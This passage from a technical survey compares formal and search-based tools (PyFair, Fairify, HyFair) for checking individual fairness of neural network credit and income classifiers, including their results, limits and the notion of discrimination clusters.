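These proofs mostly concern attribute swaps, so they also don't rule out discrimination through proxies. Biswas and Rajan also allow a stricter check, closer to the Lipschitz condition, in which other features may differ slightly, such as age by up to five years.

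### PyFair and Fairify

*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) introduced PyFair, an extension of the earlier tool PyCT. PyCT runs a network on a real record and tracks which neurons are active. A solver then looks for a different value of the sensitive attribute that would activate other neurons, and PyCT checks whether the decision changes. PyFair applies the same procedure to a double network, similar to Fairify's two copies, so it can search beyond the records it starts with.

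On 25 networks for income, bank marketing and credit, PyCT found violations in 23 and Fairify in 19. Only PyCT found violations in five of the networks, and only Fairify found one in another. Fairify had a limit of 1,800 seconds per network, while PyCT ran for up to 17 hours. PyCT reportedly found violations in 20 of its 23 networks within 1,800 seconds, so an equal limit would almost remove its advantage. This comparison is rough because PyCT divided its work among 30 parallel processes and the two tools' times were recorded differently.

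PyFair found violations in 15 of 17 networks when several sensitive attributes could change together. Proving fairness was much harder. Huang and colleagues made five credit networks fair by cutting every connection from the applicant's age. PyFair proved only two of them fair within its 1,800-second limit, one of them two seconds before the limit, and reached no conclusion about the other three.

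*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) instead starts training from a network that is already fair. Fairify confirmed that these starting networks were fair for every possible input on all the datasets tested.

### Violations that may affect nobody

Huang and colleagues tested four of the bank marketing networks by drawing 100 random records 100 times and changing each person's age at random. No decision changed, yet PyCT and Fairify both found violations in all four networks. The solvers may have tested ages that random draws rarely produce. Retraining other networks to reduce bias cut the violation rate in random tests from 9.3% to between 1.0% and 2.6%, but each network still had at least one violation.

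Whether such a violation matters depends partly on who could submit the input. Fairify takes each feature's range from the training data. Unless the evaluator adds further rules, the solver can combine any values within those ranges, so it might return a 20-year-old with 40 years of work experience. Nobody will apply with that record, so the violation harms no one, but it does show that the network uses the sensitive attribute.

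If changing C's sex changed the decision, by contrast, one member of the pair would be a real applicant, although the male version would resemble no man in the data. An evaluator could therefore check whether at least one member of a pair resembles someone who has applied or might apply, by measuring how far that member is from the nearest real record. A strict limit on this distance would again exclude people with unusual records.

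Biswas and Rajan's "targeted fairness" narrows the search in advance by restricting the proof to chosen applicants, such as people in sales with at least a high-school education who work more than 50 hours a week. A lender could use this to verify the region where most of its applicants are, then report separately on the rest. Small regions are also easier to verify.

### Discrimination clusters

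A single violation doesn't show how much a person's score depends on the sensitive attributes. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) measures this by keeping a person's other features fixed and trying different combinations of sensitive attributes, such as race, sex and age. It divides the scores from 0 to 1 into bands 0.05 wide and counts how many bands the results fall into. Suppose five versions of one applicant score 0.12, 0.14, 0.31, 0.33 and 0.58. These scores fall into three bands, so the model is 3-discriminant for that applicant.

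The tool HyFair uses a solver to find a first violation and then searches randomly for inputs with a higher count. In six of 12 networks trained on the Adult data, it found inputs whose scores fell into all 20 bands. People with the same job, education and working hours could therefore receive almost any score, depending on their sensitive attributes. In six bank marketing networks, the highest counts were between 6 and 9.

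These are extreme cases, because the search looks for the highest count. In one Adult network, only about four of 2,245 discriminatory inputs reached the network's maximum of 19. Age may account for some of the spread, and not all of its influence on predicted income is unfair. The count also does not measure how far apart the scores are. An applicant whose versions score 0.02 and 0.98 has a count of 2, while one whose versions are spread between 0.41 and 0.59 could have a count of 4.

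HyFair found more violations than Fairify in 17 of 20 networks. In two of the other three, HyFair found none, and Akash and colleagues describe those two networks as certified fair. Fairify, however, found violations in both. The two tools may have encoded the networks or the definition of a violation differently, or HyFair's solver may have stopped without a proof. An evaluator who relies on a certificate should therefore check it against violations found by other tools.

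Counting bands can also reveal harm that counting violations would miss. When Akash and colleagues retrained networks on examples of discrimination, they usually found fewer violations, but the worst cases often became more severe. In the Adult network with a maximum of 19 bands, retraining reduced the violations found from 2,245 to 1,244 but raised the maximum to 20.
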